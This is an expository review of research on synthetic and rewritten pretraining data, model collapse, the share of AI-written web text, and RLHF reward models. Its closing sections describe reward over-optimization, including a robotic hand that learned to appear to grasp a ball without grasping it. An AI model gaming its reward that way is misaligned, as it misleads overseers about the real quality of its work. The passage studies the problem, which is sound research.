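Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) compares rewriting text with repeating it. The team trained an early version of the model on encyclopedia text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.8% after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over a single rewrite, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewrites. Most of the gain came from the first rewrite. This could be due to clearer wording or to facts that the rewriter added, although the team checked that each rewrite matched its source in meaning. In the full training set, the team rewrote each body of text at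 most twice. The report lists factual accuracy, unintended toxicity and use on very large datasets as unsolved problems.

*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports higher average scores than Nemotron-CC's synthetic text at every model size tested, by 3.1 percentage points at 1 billion parameters, 2.0 at 3 billion and 2.6 at 8 billion. The 8-billion result is useful because most rewriting experiments use smaller models, but the company was testing its own product. Niklaus and colleagues tried two of the BeyondWeb prompts, which ask for a summary or a continuation of the page, and neither did better than DCLM-Baseline. The complete dataset may still be better than text made with those two prompts.

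### Format and the size of the rewriter

To compare prompts fairly, Niklaus and colleagues kept the source pages, the rewriting model and the amount of training the same. Half of each training set was original text from FineWeb's most educational pages, and the other half was rewrites of such pages by the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open Google model.

| Training text | Average score |
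|---|---|
| Original pages only | 11.82 |
| Original pages and Wikipedia-style rewrites | 13.14 |
| DCLM-Baseline only | 13.77 |
| Original pages and tutorials | 14.30 |
| Original pages and lists of frequent questions | 14.45 |
| Original pages and Nemotron-CC's question-and-answer pairs | 14.58 |
| Original pages and tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Original pages and maths problems | 15.31 |

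Even plain paraphrase improved on the source pages, but it did worse than the DCLM-Baseline dataset. Only the more structured formats did better than DCLM-Baseline.

Part of their advantage may come from resembling the tests. In a closer comparison, tables raised the score on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, by 18.7 points over DCLM-Baseline. That alone adds almost 1.6 points to an average of 12 tests. The best version of FinePhrase, the 486-billion-token dataset the group built from these findings, led DCLM-Baseline by 3.4 points overall. Tables also lowered the score on HellaSwag, the test of sensible endings. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better training text with text in the format of the tests.

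The group tested five sizes of Gemma 3 as rewriters and found that the training text improved little beyond 1 billion parameters, which suggests that the benefit of rewriting doesn't come mainly from the rewriter's knowledge. With maths problems, the score was 13.80 for the 270-million-parameter rewriter, 15.31 for 1 billion and 14.76 for 27 billion. The pattern was similar when the group trained a 6.2-billion-parameter model on the rewrites. One complicated prompt, in which the rewriter plans before writing, did work better with a 4-billion-parameter rewriter.

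Variety seems to matter more than following the instructions exactly. Qwen3's maths rewrites all contained a problem and a solution, but 7,619 of 10,000 began with the same heading. SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time, but its rewrites gave an average score of 16.55 across the four new formats, compared with 14.49 for Qwen3's. SmolLM2 had earlier been trained on rewriting tasks, which may also have helped.

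These comparisons do not rule out the possibility that the rewriter's knowledge contributes. SmolLM2 has only 1.7 billion parameters, but it trained on 11 trillion tokens, about 500 times as many as the models that learned from its rewrites. Even a small rewriter can pass on information from text that the new model never saw.

### Rewriting pages that filters discard

Rewriting could also recover some of the text that strict filters remove. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote FineWeb pages with the lowest educational scores as tutorials and mixed them with an equal amount of high-scoring original text. The resulting model scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for one trained only on the high-scoring text and 8.83 for one trained only on the low-scoring text. Tutorials made from high-scoring pages gave a higher result, 14.30, so rewriting reduced the difference in quality but did not remove it.

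A developer could use the compute for rewriting on extra training instead. *RePro* (2025) compares the two options using a pool of 72 billion tokens. One model with about 1 billion parameters trained partly on rewrites, while another used the same total compute to make four passes over the best 28.8 billion original tokens. The first model did better in all five categories of test. If this holds for larger pools, developers could use rewriting to recover some of the 90% or more of web text that a strict filter discards.

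### A scaling law with a rewrite fraction

Roberts and colleagues set out to predict how much of a training set should consist of rewrites. They add the rewrite fraction R, the share of training tokens that are rewrites, to the Chinchilla law:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

T is the number of distinct natural tokens, and F is a penalty for repeating them, adapted from the law of Lovelace and colleagues. F is zero when natural text is plentiful. The new part is E(R), which replaces the constant E:

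E(R) = E₀ − λₙ ln(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ ln(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

A model with unlimited parameters and data would predict its training mixture perfectly, but it would still predict the test text imperfectly if that text differed from the mixture. The formula divides the test text into a part that natural pages cover better, with weight λₙ, and a part that rewrites cover better, with weight λₛ. ρₙ measures how well rewrites cover the first part, and ρₛ measures how well natural pages cover the second. Raising R therefore increases the loss on one part and reduces it on the other.

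The group fitted the law to about 600 training runs on FineWeb-Edu text and SmolLM2's rewrites of that text, taken from FinePhrase. It expressed loss in bits per byte, which measures the model's uncertainty per byte of text instead of per token, and averaged it over the 16 sources in the Paloma test collection. The table shows the result of applying the fitted constants to a model with 21.9 billion parameters and 76 billion training tokens, which the group trained at four rewrite fractions.

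| Rewrite fraction | Loss from having less natural text | Loss from having few rewrites | Predicted total | Measured total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.104 | 1.066 | 1.061 |
| 0.32 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.984 | 0.983 |
| 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.986 | 0.988 |
| 1.00 | 0.089 | 0 | 1.051 | 1.052 |

The totals also include 0.140 for limited model size, 0.120 for limited text and 0.701 for E₀. The final fit included the run with a fraction of 0.32, so its close match is not an independent test. In a stricter test, the group fitted the law only to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations and used it to forecast the losses of these four runs, which used 33 times as much compute. The measured losses were 0.9 to 1.4% below the forecasts. The fraction chosen in advance, 0.32, gave the lowest loss of the four.

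### The cost of rewriting

Rewrites take compute to produce, so a fixed budget buys fewer training tokens when R is higher. Reading a token of the source takes two operations for each of the rewriter's parameters, and writing a token takes another two. If a rewrite is as long as its source, the total compute is

C = 6ND + 4NᵣRD

where Nᵣ is the number of parameters in the rewriter. The table shows the cost at a rewrite fraction of 0.32.

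| Target model | Training tokens | Rewriter | Training (operations) | Rewriting (operations) | Rewriting relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion parameters | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 125% |
| 21.9 billion parameters | 76 billion | 1.7 billion parameters | 1.0 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.7% |
| 21.9 billion parameters | 76 billion | 21.9 billion parameters | 1.0 × 10²² | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 21% |

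The compute needed for rewriting explains why the best fraction rises with total compute. For Paloma, the best fraction is under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, where the rewriter is about six times as large as the target model. It is 32% at 10²² operations, where rewriting takes almost no compute by comparison. A rewriter as large as the target model adds two thirds to the compute used for each rewritten token.

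Comparisons that leave out the compute used for rewriting can therefore mislead. Maini and colleagues report that rewrites made pretraining about three times faster. By this formula, rewriting a token with their 7-billion-parameter model takes 3.6 times as much compute as training their 1.3-billion-parameter model on it. If half the tokens were rewritten and the rewrites were used for only one training run, rewriting would use up nearly all the compute saved.

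Compute is not the main obstacle to rewriting text for large models. Rewriting all of the roughly 100 trillion distinct usable tokens once with a rewriter of SmolLM2's size would take about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the compute used to train Llama 3-70B. This estimate leaves out the compute needed to train the rewriter. It also assumes that all operations run equally fast, although chips often run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

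### Can a model surpass its rewriter?

The run with 32% rewrites had a lower loss than SmolLM2 on 10 of Paloma's 16 sources, with about a tenth of the training compute. So the rewriter's ability is not a strict limit on what a model can learn from a mixture that includes its rewrites.

The comparison behind this result favored the new model. It used the post-trained version of SmolLM2, which had written the rewrites, and post-training had made that version worse at predicting ordinary text. The base version of SmolLM2 had a lower loss than the new model on 13 of the 16 sources. The new model also had almost 13 times as many parameters as SmolLM2. Even the run without rewrites surpassed the post-trained version on six sources. The run with rewrites did so on four more, each by less than 0.01 bits per byte.

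The average gain also came largely from material that FineWeb-Edu lacks. A source of program code accounts for a third of the improvement over the run without rewrites. The loss fell by only 0.010 on Wikipedia text and rose by 0.001 on C4. SmolLM2 had trained on specialised collections of maths and code, so its rewrites could contain some of what it had learned from them. When the group trained on rewrites alone, the loss on code tests fell from 1.04 to 0.53, although less than 1% of the lines in the rewrites were code.

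The best fraction therefore depends on the task. With unlimited compute, the fitted optimum is about a third for Paloma, 77% for a set of question-answering tests and 100% for maths and code. Within the question-answering set, it is above 80% for science and exam questions but below 10% for HellaSwag. The forecasts were less accurate outside Paloma. At 10²² operations, the measured loss was higher than predicted by 4% for question answering, 14% for maths and 32% for code.

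The run with 32% rewrites had a clearly lower loss on the correct answers to the questions than the run without rewrites, but its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 62.2% compared with 61.9%. Training on rewrites alone lowered accuracy to 59.4%.

Other experiments also favour mixing rewrites with natural text, though in different proportions. Niklaus and colleagues got their best test scores with 60 to 80% rewrites. Roberts and colleagues note that *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which covers more than a thousand models, found that the best share was near 30% and that rewrites alone were worse than natural text. That study did not account for the resources needed to produce the rewrites.

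Rewriting helps less when the natural dataset is stronger. When Roberts and colleagues replaced FineWeb-Edu with DCLM text, the best fraction fell to about 8%. Even without counting the compute used for rewriting, the estimated gain was 0.006 bits per byte, compared with 0.083 on FineWeb-Edu. A developer with broad, well-chosen training text should therefore expect a much smaller gain than the main results suggest, at least while natural text is plentiful.

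### Rewriting without a better model

The hardest test of the fourth premise is a developer that has used up its text and has no stronger model to use. Roberts and colleagues simulated this with a fixed set of 5 billion FineWeb-Edu tokens and target models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each target, they trained a rewriter of the same size with one pass over the same tokens, then used it to produce many versions of those documents. They trained each target model on a mixture of original text, which could be repeated, and rewrites, which the model saw only once.

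To make each rewriter follow instructions, the group also trained it on rewrites by GLM-5.2, a much stronger outside model. These rewrites totaled 7 million tokens, or 0.14% of the original text, which is enough to teach a format but too little to carry much general knowledge. The group also used GLM-5.2 and another outside model to choose the best version of each rewriter.

For the model with 3 billion parameters, the largest compute budget was enough for 24 passes over the original text. The best mixture tested at that budget was 71% rewrites. It contained about 4.7 passes over the original text and 58 billion tokens of rewrites, or 11 to 12 times the length of the original, and gave a loss on Paloma of about 1.16 bits per byte. Using the whole budget to repeat the original text gave a loss of 1.51. The model overfitted badly in that run, after reaching a lowest loss of 1.24.

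At every model size, the best mixture also reached a lower loss than natural text alone did at any budget. New wording and emphasis therefore seem to help even when the rewriter has almost no additional knowledge. One likely reason is that a model cannot lower its loss on a new version of a page just by memorising the exact words of an old one.

The size of the gain is less certain. The group chose its training settings on a small model trained on 2.5 billion tokens and did not tune them for many passes over the same text. The run on natural text might have narrowed the gap with weight decay as strong as Kim and colleagues used. The budgets also exclude training the rewriter, which takes the equivalent of one pass. Including it would add about 4% to the largest budget but a third to the smallest, which was three passes.

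Question answering benefited less from rewrites. On these tests, natural text alone gave the best results for the 3-billion-parameter model up to a budget of six passes, and for the 550-million-parameter model at every budget but one. Maths and code benefited from rewrites at every model size and budget.

The experiments are also far smaller than the training runs of leading models. The largest run, at 10²² operations, used about one five-thousandth of the estimated compute for Llama 4 Behemoth, and the 5 billion tokens of original text are about one seven-thousandth of Qwen3's training set. The benefit could shrink at larger scale. The model with 3 billion parameters had 0.6 parameters for each distinct natural token, 12 times the Chinchilla ratio, and rewrites would have less overfitting to prevent if a leading developer trained a model closer to that ratio.

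## Whether training on model output degrades models

A developer who trains on rewrites chooses the source documents and usually keeps the original text. Model-written text on the web is harder to control because it may have no human source, and developers who crawl the web collect it without knowing which pages contain it. If each new model trains on its predecessors' output, small errors could build up from one model to the next, which researchers call model collapse. If developers could not avoid model collapse, that would support the fourth premise, that nothing can substitute for new human text.

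### Three claims behind one term

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which models degrade over generations because the output of each generation pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare words, facts and styles in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original text and often varies much less.

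Other researchers use the term differently. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found at least four meanings in the literature. For the scarcity argument, it helps to separate three claims: that the tails of the distribution disappear, that average quality falls with each generation, and that scaling stops, meaning more data no longer lowers the loss. Each can be true without the others. A model could forget thousands of rare words with hardly any effect on its average loss, and its loss could stop falling without rising.

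### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small open model from Meta. They first trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles, which reduced its perplexity on unseen articles from 115 to 34. They then split the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and so on for nine generations. They ran the whole process five times.

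When later generations trained on none of the original text, they lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Since the first model had a perplexity of 34, this appears to mean that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly, although these models trained for ten epochs instead of five.

Later generations of the model produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, which suggests that variety was shrinking. They also produced some text that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of church architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

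The experiment therefore supports the claims about tails and average quality. It did not test whether scaling stops, because every dataset was the same size. It may also exaggerate the loss of variety, because the models generated text with beam search. This method looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing tokens at random, so it removes unusual text even if the model has learned it.

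### Fitting a normal distribution to its own samples

A much simpler model shows why variety shrinks. Draw n numbers from a normal distribution, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw n numbers from the fit, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which makes the observed numbers as probable as possible, sets the variance to

s² = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x̄ is the average of the sample. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so the expected estimate is only (1 − 1/n) times the true variance. The next round starts from this smaller value. After k rounds, the expected variance is

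σ² × (1 − 1/n)^k

With n = 100, it falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original, after 100 rounds.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99%, so the variance shrinks in most chains and grows enough in a few to hold the average steady. With n = 100, a typical chain has about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds, compared with about 13% with the uncorrected estimate.

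The process is slow when samples are large. With a million numbers per round, 100 rounds lower the expected variance by only 0.01%. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that collapse takes roughly n rounds. They also studied a model that learns only how often each word occurs. If a word appears λ times in the original text, the probability that it survives k rounds is at least

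1 − e^(−λ/k)

After ten rounds, this guarantees a survival chance of about 10% for a word that appeared once, 63% for a word that appeared ten times, and over 99.99% for a word that appeared 100 times. Rare words tend to disappear first, and common words can last for a very long time.

These calculations include only the error from drawing a finite sample, so real language models could collapse faster. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a model's limited size and its training procedure also cause errors, which a larger sample doesn't remove.

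### Adding model output instead of replacing human text

In the simplest chains, each generation's output replaces all earlier data. On the web, however, old pages remain available alongside new ones, and archives such as Common Crawl keep copies. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two cases using TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new dataset of the same size, which either replaced the earlier data or was added to it, and the next model trained from scratch on the result. The table gives the loss on held-out stories.

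| Model | First model | Fourth model, output added | Fourth model, output replaces data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 12 million parameters | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

A low temperature makes a model choose probable tokens more often. The second row shows how much damage this does when nothing replaces the lost rare text.

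Models in the chains that added new output to the old text also trained on more text in total. To check whether this explained the result, the group ran another chain in which the datasets grew just as fast but consisted entirely of the previous model's output. The fourth 9-million-parameter model in that chain had a loss of 2.18. Training on more text slowed the decline but didn't prevent it unless the old text was kept.

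The group also proved a version of this result for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If each round's output replaces the old data, the error after n rounds is n times the first model's error. If the output joins the old data, the error is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The data from round i make up only 1/i of the dataset that the next model receives, so each round adds less error than the one before.

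In this model, keeping the old data limits the error and prevents collapse, but adding synthetic data does not lower the error as new human data would. After ten rounds of adding model output, the error is 1.55 times the original, whereas ten equal batches of new human data would cut it to about a tenth. The language models improved slightly, though this may be because they trained for more steps.

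The experiment also provides little evidence about rare text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories at a kindergarten reading level, so the stories contained few unusual words or facts that later models could lose. In a similar test with pictures of faces, variety fell even when the old data stayed in the training set. The models still produced faces of men and women, but seemed to stop including glasses and accessories.

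Developers can also check model output before training on it. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions, of which 60 are right, and a checker accepts 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The training set then contains 57 right solutions and two wrong ones, so its accuracy is 97% instead of 60%. Feng and colleagues argue in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) that scaling up with synthetic data requires this kind of verification. The benefit depends on which errors the checker makes. If it regularly accepts one kind of mistake, that mistake can persist through every round of training, and if it rejects unusual but correct answers, those answers still become rarer in the training data.

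### How a small synthetic share could stop scaling

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, describe collapse as a change in scaling laws. Much of the benefit of a larger dataset comes from rare patterns that appear too seldom in a smaller one for a model to learn them. If model-written text leaves these patterns out, a model cannot learn them by training on more of it.

In a later paper, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that mixing in real data does not solve the problem. They analyse linear regression with a fixed share p of synthetic examples and find that, for large datasets, the error is approximately

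σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, d is the number of weights to estimate, n is the number of examples, and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic examples departs from the real one. More data shrink the first term but not the second. So with any fixed share of synthetic data, however small, the error has a floor unless the synthetic examples follow the real rule exactly.

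The paper's abstract gives 1% as an example of a harmful share, while the literature survey in *Context Collapse* (2026) cites 0.1%. The formula has no threshold, so neither figure should be read as one. With σ² and c² both equal to one, a share of 1% adds 0.0001 to the error, and the first term falls to that level only at 10,000 examples per weight. With a share of 10%, the two terms are equal at 100 examples per weight.

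This does not contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who study whether the error grows without limit, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues study whether it keeps falling as data are added. In linear regression, the error stays bounded but does not keep falling.

The floor depends on strong assumptions. All the synthetic examples follow the same wrong rule, so their errors do not average out. The regression also has to fit one rule to all the data without information about which examples are synthetic, whereas a language model may learn to treat different kinds of text differently. The paper's definition of synthetic data covers any data that differ from the test distribution, including text by people. By that definition, Reddit posts would be synthetic data for a model tested on encyclopedia articles, yet developers routinely train on mixtures of such sources.

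The evidence from language models is weaker than the theorem. The group trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on simple stories, had it write more stories, and mixed these with the originals. With even a moderate share of synthetic stories, the loss fell more slowly as tokens were added. The group expects the loss to level off eventually, but the experiment did not show this. A plateau did appear in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits.

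### How much of the web models have written

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 24% of Common Crawl pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. They ran two AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from snapshots taken between 2019 and August 2026, and corrected for false positives and false negatives, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022.

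| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most linked-to sites | 11.6% |
| Least linked-to sites | 27.5% |

A developer who favours educational and well-known sites would therefore collect less of this text than one who samples pages at random. The figures also count pages, not tokens, and an edited page may be mostly human writing, so the share of model-written tokens could be lower.

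Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026, less than a third of the other group's estimate for English. Their Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used one of the same detectors but did not correct for the detector's mistakes. It also used a different cut-off for how much AI editing counts. These two differences may explain the gap.

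The share is higher among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the marketing firm Graphite found that AI was the main author of 48% of new English articles within two years of that release, and that the share has stayed near half since early 2025. Human text is therefore growing more slowly than the web as a whole. This has very little effect on the date that Villalobos and colleagues forecast, because their forecast relies mainly on text that already exists.

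### Whether newly trained models have suffered

These surveys measure how common model-written text is, but none trained a language model on it to measure the harm. *SynthSentry* (2026) trained models on contaminated data and on data with suspected synthetic text removed. It could not reproduce any loss of accuracy from the contamination, and the removal discarded useful text. This is only weak evidence that the harm is small, because one experiment may miss an effect on larger models or on rare knowledge.

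Adding a moderate share of model-rewritten text improved models in larger experiments, including those in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, which treats a single round of training as a test of model collapse. But rewrites of chosen documents may be much better than typical AI-written web pages. Leading models have kept improving, but they might have improved faster on cleaner text. A direct test would be to train two identical models, one on text from before 2022 and the other on an equal amount of text from after, with the same filtering.

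Loss of variety may be easier to detect. Bestvater and colleagues report that em dashes are about twice as common on the web as in 2023, and that phrases like "it's not just X, it's Y" are nearly three times as common. Visokay and colleagues warn that future models could write less like people and more like earlier models. A model could pick up these patterns without losing accuracy on exam questions.

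### The information argument

A more general objection is that a model's output cannot contain more information about the world than its training data did. It rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If someone produces a result from data and has no other access to what the data describe, the result cannot contain more information about that subject than the data do. Adding randomness does not help, because a coin toss carries no information about the world.

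The theorem applies fully to a closed chain in which each model learns only from the previous model's output. In such a chain, no later model can recover a fact that an earlier one lost. Shumailov and colleagues similarly note that information can disappear at every round of sampling.

Most practical uses of model-written text bring in outside information, so they are not closed in this way. If a travel writer asks a model for 16 descriptions of Lima and publishes the most accurate one, the choice adds up to four bits of information from the writer's knowledge, since 16 is 2⁴. The writer can add much more by correcting a street name or describing a new museum. A model that searches the web or reads a thermometer also gets information that was not in its training data. Automatic checkers can add information too, for example when a test shows how software behaves. So can a rewriter trained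 on documents the new model has never seen.

A closed chain can still produce useful training text, because the theorem does not account for the computation needed to derive a result. The number 8,051 already determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so a page that lists them adds no information in the theorem's sense, but it saves the reader from having to compute them. Similarly, a model can combine facts from two distant documents or write out the missing steps of a proof, and the next model can learn the result directly.

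A model also does not learn everything in its training data, so it can learn more from a better presentation of the same information. This is why Kim and colleagues could improve a single model with their ensemble's output, and why a model can outperform the one that rewrote its training data without violating the theorem.

Computation cannot supply facts that neither the training data nor any outside source determines. A model with text only up to 2025 can work out new consequences of old theorems, but not who won an election in 2026 or what a new drug did in a trial, because someone has to observe and record those results.

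## Human labels and reward models

Developers cannot determine from text alone which of two answers a user would prefer, and people write demonstrations and state preferences far more slowly than computers process text. Developers therefore try to get a lot of training out of each human judgement. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model's predictions replace further human judgements.

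### One prompt, from demonstration to reinforcement learning

OpenAI used this method to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe. The question "What should I see in Lima in one day?" would go through four steps:

1. **Demonstration.** A labeller writes a good itinerary, and the model trains to predict it token by token.
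2. **Ranking.** The model writes several itineraries of its own, and a labeller puts them in order from best to worst.
3. **Reward model.** A second model learns to score itineraries so that those the labeller ranked higher get higher scores.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The first model writes new itineraries, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. No person has to read them.

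A single ranking of K outputs provides one comparison for every pair. Each output pairs with K − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. Four outputs give six comparisons, and nine give 36.

These comparisons overlap, however. If a labeller ranks itinerary B above D and D above A, then B also ranks above A. Nine outputs have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could carry. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together.

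### The Bradley–Terry model

The reward model gives each output a single number, r. A formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry turns two such scores into the probability that a labeller prefers output a to output b:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If one itinerary scores 1.5 and another 0.5, the difference is 1 and the first has a 73% chance of being preferred. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

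Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices more probable. The loss for one comparison has the same formula as the loss for a token in pretraining, with the labeller's choice in place of the next token. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks the first itinerary and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a less probable choice changes the scores more. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them the same.

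The formula treats disagreement as random variation around one shared scale. If half of all travellers want museums and the other half want beaches, a museum tour and a beach tour get the same score, and the model doesn't learn to ask which one a traveller prefers.

### What 40 labellers did for GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The table shows the training data for each stage.

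| Stage | Training prompts | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | Written answers |
| Reward model | 33,207 | Rankings of four to nine outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | None |

Each ranking gave six to 36 comparisons, so the second stage had between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the group removed ties. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts written by labellers and 88 for prompts written by customers. Including those set aside for validation, they total about 620,000 tokens, roughly the length of five novels.

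In the last stage, the model generated 256,000 responses, about eight for each prompt, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters scored them all. The reward model could have scored millions more without further work by the labellers.

Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's output 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only the text provided. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so InstructGPT was not fitted only to the tastes of the 40 labellers who had produced it.

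These users therefore gained more from a modest amount of human labelling than from a hundredfold increase in model size. The loss on unseen demonstrations would not have shown the whole gain, because it began to rise after the first of 16 epochs even though further epochs still improved human ratings.

InstructGPT started from GPT-3 and already had its knowledge, so the labels did not replace pretraining. They mainly made the model better at applying that knowledge to the task a user had in mind. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on some standard tests, including HellaSwag and French-to-English translation, although mixing in ordinary pretraining text made these declines smaller.

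The reward model correctly predicted the choices of the labellers who produced its training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Two labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model that is accurate on ordinary outputs may become less accurate as reinforcement learning changes those outputs. Suppose labellers tend to prefer longer travel itineraries because they contain more detail. The reward model may learn to reward length itself, and then give its highest score to a one-day itinerary with 40 sights, more than anyone could visit. Training a language model to raise an imperfect score until the true quality of its outputs falls is called over-optimization, a form of reward hacking.

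Measuring this with people would take a very large number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and checked the results with the gold model.

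They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. To measure how far each method moved the outputs away from the original model's, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the new outputs are ones that the original model would rarely have written. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows these curves:

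Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α determines how quickly the true score rises at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the gains. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Taking α = 1 and β = 0.2 for illustration, the gain is 1.14 for the best of 60 answers, 1.25 for the best of 1,000 and 1.16 for the best of 60,000. A thousand times as many answers as the first case would therefore bring almost no benefit. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

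Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much higher score. Repeated pretraining text, by contrast, keeps most of its value for about four passes.

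Many developers penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, as Ouyang and colleagues did. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not raise the highest gold score the model could reach, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings. A more promising remedy is to collect new labels on the model's latest outputs and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that dividing a run into k such rounds would add βd ln k to the final score, but they did not test this.

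The experiment measures only the gap between a reward model and its labels. The labels can also differ from what people want, because a labeller may choose an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. More labels of the same kind would not correct such a mistake.

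Some newer methods train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of people's. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimization with both kinds of training, and also when a model only selects among finished answers.

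### What more comparisons add

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the most recent test, measured how the best achievable score depends on the number of comparisons, M. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had 0.6 to 4 billion. The researchers increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and recorded the highest gold score reached by picking the best of up to 8,192 answers.

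The peak grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Under this rule, going from 60,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises the peak only about four fifths as much as going from 600 to 6,000. For the smallest reward model, this formula explains 99.2% of the variation in the peak, a plain logarithm explains 99.0%, and a straight line explains 57.1%. The first two fits are too close to tell which is right, but returns diminish quickly under either.

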